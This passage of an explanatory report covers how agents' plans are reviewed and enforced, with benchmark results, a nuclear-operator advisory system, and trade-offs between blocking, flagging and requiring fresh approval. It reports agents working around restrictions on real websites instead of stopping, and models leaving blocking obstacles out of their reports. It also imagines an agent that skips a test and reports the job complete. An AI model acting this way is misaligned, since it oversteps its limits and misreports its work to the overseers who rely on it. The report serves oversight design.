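| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

Most of DeepSeek's gain came from tasks where the correct response was to refuse the customer's request. It refused in 68.6% of these tasks when given the original rules, 93.0% when given the program text and 100% when given one routine at a time. Acting when it should refuse is the more dangerous error, so these results matter more than the overall score.

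Showing one routine at a time made the two weak models worse. GPT-4o-mini often kept checking after it had completed the customer's request. The method helped both strong models across seven kinds of business, but for Qwen3.7-Plus the difference on the banking tasks alone was too small to be certain. The researchers recommend testing each model before using the method.

The program-like appearance seems to matter less than the content. When the researchers rewrote the program as ordinary prose, with the same checks in the same order, DeepSeek's pass rate was 88.0%, about the same as with the program text. Adding instructions for each check to the original rules, without reorganising them, raised the pass rate only to 76.8%. But the compiler needs machine-readable rules, so someone still has to translate a manual written for people.

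### Support for nuclear operators

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that advises nuclear operators as they follow procedures on digital control panels, where finding the right screen is part of the work. One component, AutoGraph, builds a map of the screens by recording how operators use them, then links each step of a procedure to a path through those screens. The map limits the AI to controls that exist.

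Two other components estimate the risk of a proposed path. One simulates the operator's memory and attention to predict how long the work will take and where they may get confused. The other uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error. If the combined risk exceeds a threshold, the system must get the operator's approval before acting.

This puts the hold where the risk is high at that moment, which a writer can't know in advance. But if the language model underestimates the risk, nobody gets asked. The system also relies on software to diagnose what started the emergency. If that diagnosis determines which procedure the operator sees first, a wrong diagnosis could cause the kind of harm that function-oriented procedures were meant to limit. Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, so its effect in a working control room is unknown.

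### What agents do when something blocks them

Departures also occur in developers' own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes actions that Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

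OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. But in two tests they were more likely to omit from their reports that something, such as a missing file, had blocked part of the job. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much rarer.

The second problem makes the first harder to find for someone who approved the plan. If the agent in the shop's plan can't restore the backup to test-1, it might use a different server, or skip the test and report that the move is complete. Either way, the manager would keep relying on a step that never happened. "Stop and report" therefore has to cover obstacles as well as failed checks. The record should also come from the software that runs the agent's tools, not from the agent's summary.

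### Block, flag or ask again

Software can detect a departure from the plan only if the plan's steps are specific. The step "Clean up" permits almost any deletion, but if the step is "Delete 'customers' from db-old-1", software can check that the agent is about to perform the right action on the right database and server. It can detect an extra or altered action immediately, but it can detect a skipped step only when the agent starts a later one or declares the job finished. The software should therefore confirm that all earlier required steps are complete before it allows a deletion.

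The comparison also gives some protection against a planner that misstates its intentions in the plan. It would expose an action that differs from the text, but not a harmful purpose behind steps the agent carries out exactly as written.

When the software detects a departure, it can block the action, flag it and let the agent continue, or stop the agent until someone approves a new plan. Suppose an engineer finds a faulty disk in db-new-1 shortly before the move and sets up db-new-2 as the replacement server. The agent discovers this at step 5 and proposes to copy the database to db-new-2.

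If the software blocks the copy, the data stays where it was and the company loses a night's work. That loss is small here, but a block can do harm when the situation requires action. A system that enforced every written step would have made the simulator crews close the valves they had just opened. A blocked agent may also look for another way to finish the job, as Claude did. Soteria's normal mode reduces these problems by blocking only actions that break a rule. It would allow the copy to db-new-2 unless a rule limited where customer data may go.

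If the software only flags the copy, the move can finish on time. But if db-new-2 is open to other departments, the manager finds out in the morning that they could read the customers' details all night. Yu and colleagues chose flags because customers change their minds and evidence can arrive in several valid orders, so a block could stop a correct action. They still recommend hard blocks for irreversible actions. Someone also has to read the flags. Dekker describes how each small departure that ends well can become the new normal from which the next one starts. A manager who sees a log full of harmless flags could come to treat departures as normal in the same way.

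Stopping for fresh approval keeps the review meaningful, but it requires someone to be awake to give that approval. The shop's plan has the agent resume account changes if it stops during steps 1 to 7. If it stops at step 8, account changes stay paused until the manager replies, so new customers can't sign up. A plan therefore needs a safe state for the agent to wait in at each point where it may have to stop, and the reviewer should check those states along with the steps.

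Frequent stops also make the reviewer less attentive. Suppose each step has an independent 5% chance of running into something unexpected. An agent that stopped every time this happened would stop at least once in 46% of runs of a 12-step plan (1 − 0.95¹²). If it had to stop for unexpected events only at the four steps that delete data or could overwrite it, the figure would be 19%.

It seems best to choose the response according to the possible harm. For the shop, the rules might read:

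> The agent may depart from this plan by repeating a failed read up to three times. The software records each attempt. The software blocks every deletion except those in steps 7 and 12. IF the agent needs to change any other action, object, value or order, THEN it must stop and send the database manager the reason and a complete amended plan.

The planner can reduce the number of stops by writing likely changes into the plan as branches, such as switching to a named spare server. The manager then reviews these branches in advance, during the day. This works only for changes somebody foresees, and every branch adds questions to the review.

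The amended plan has to be complete because one change can affect many steps. Steps 5 to 8 all name db-new-1, and so does a precondition. If the agent asks only to change the server in steps 5 and 6, the copy succeeds and the check passes, but step 8 then switches the shop to db-new-1, which has a faulty disk and no customer data. The manager can find this problem without reviewing the whole plan again, by looking for every later step that names the old server or relies on a fact that the changed step was supposed to establish.
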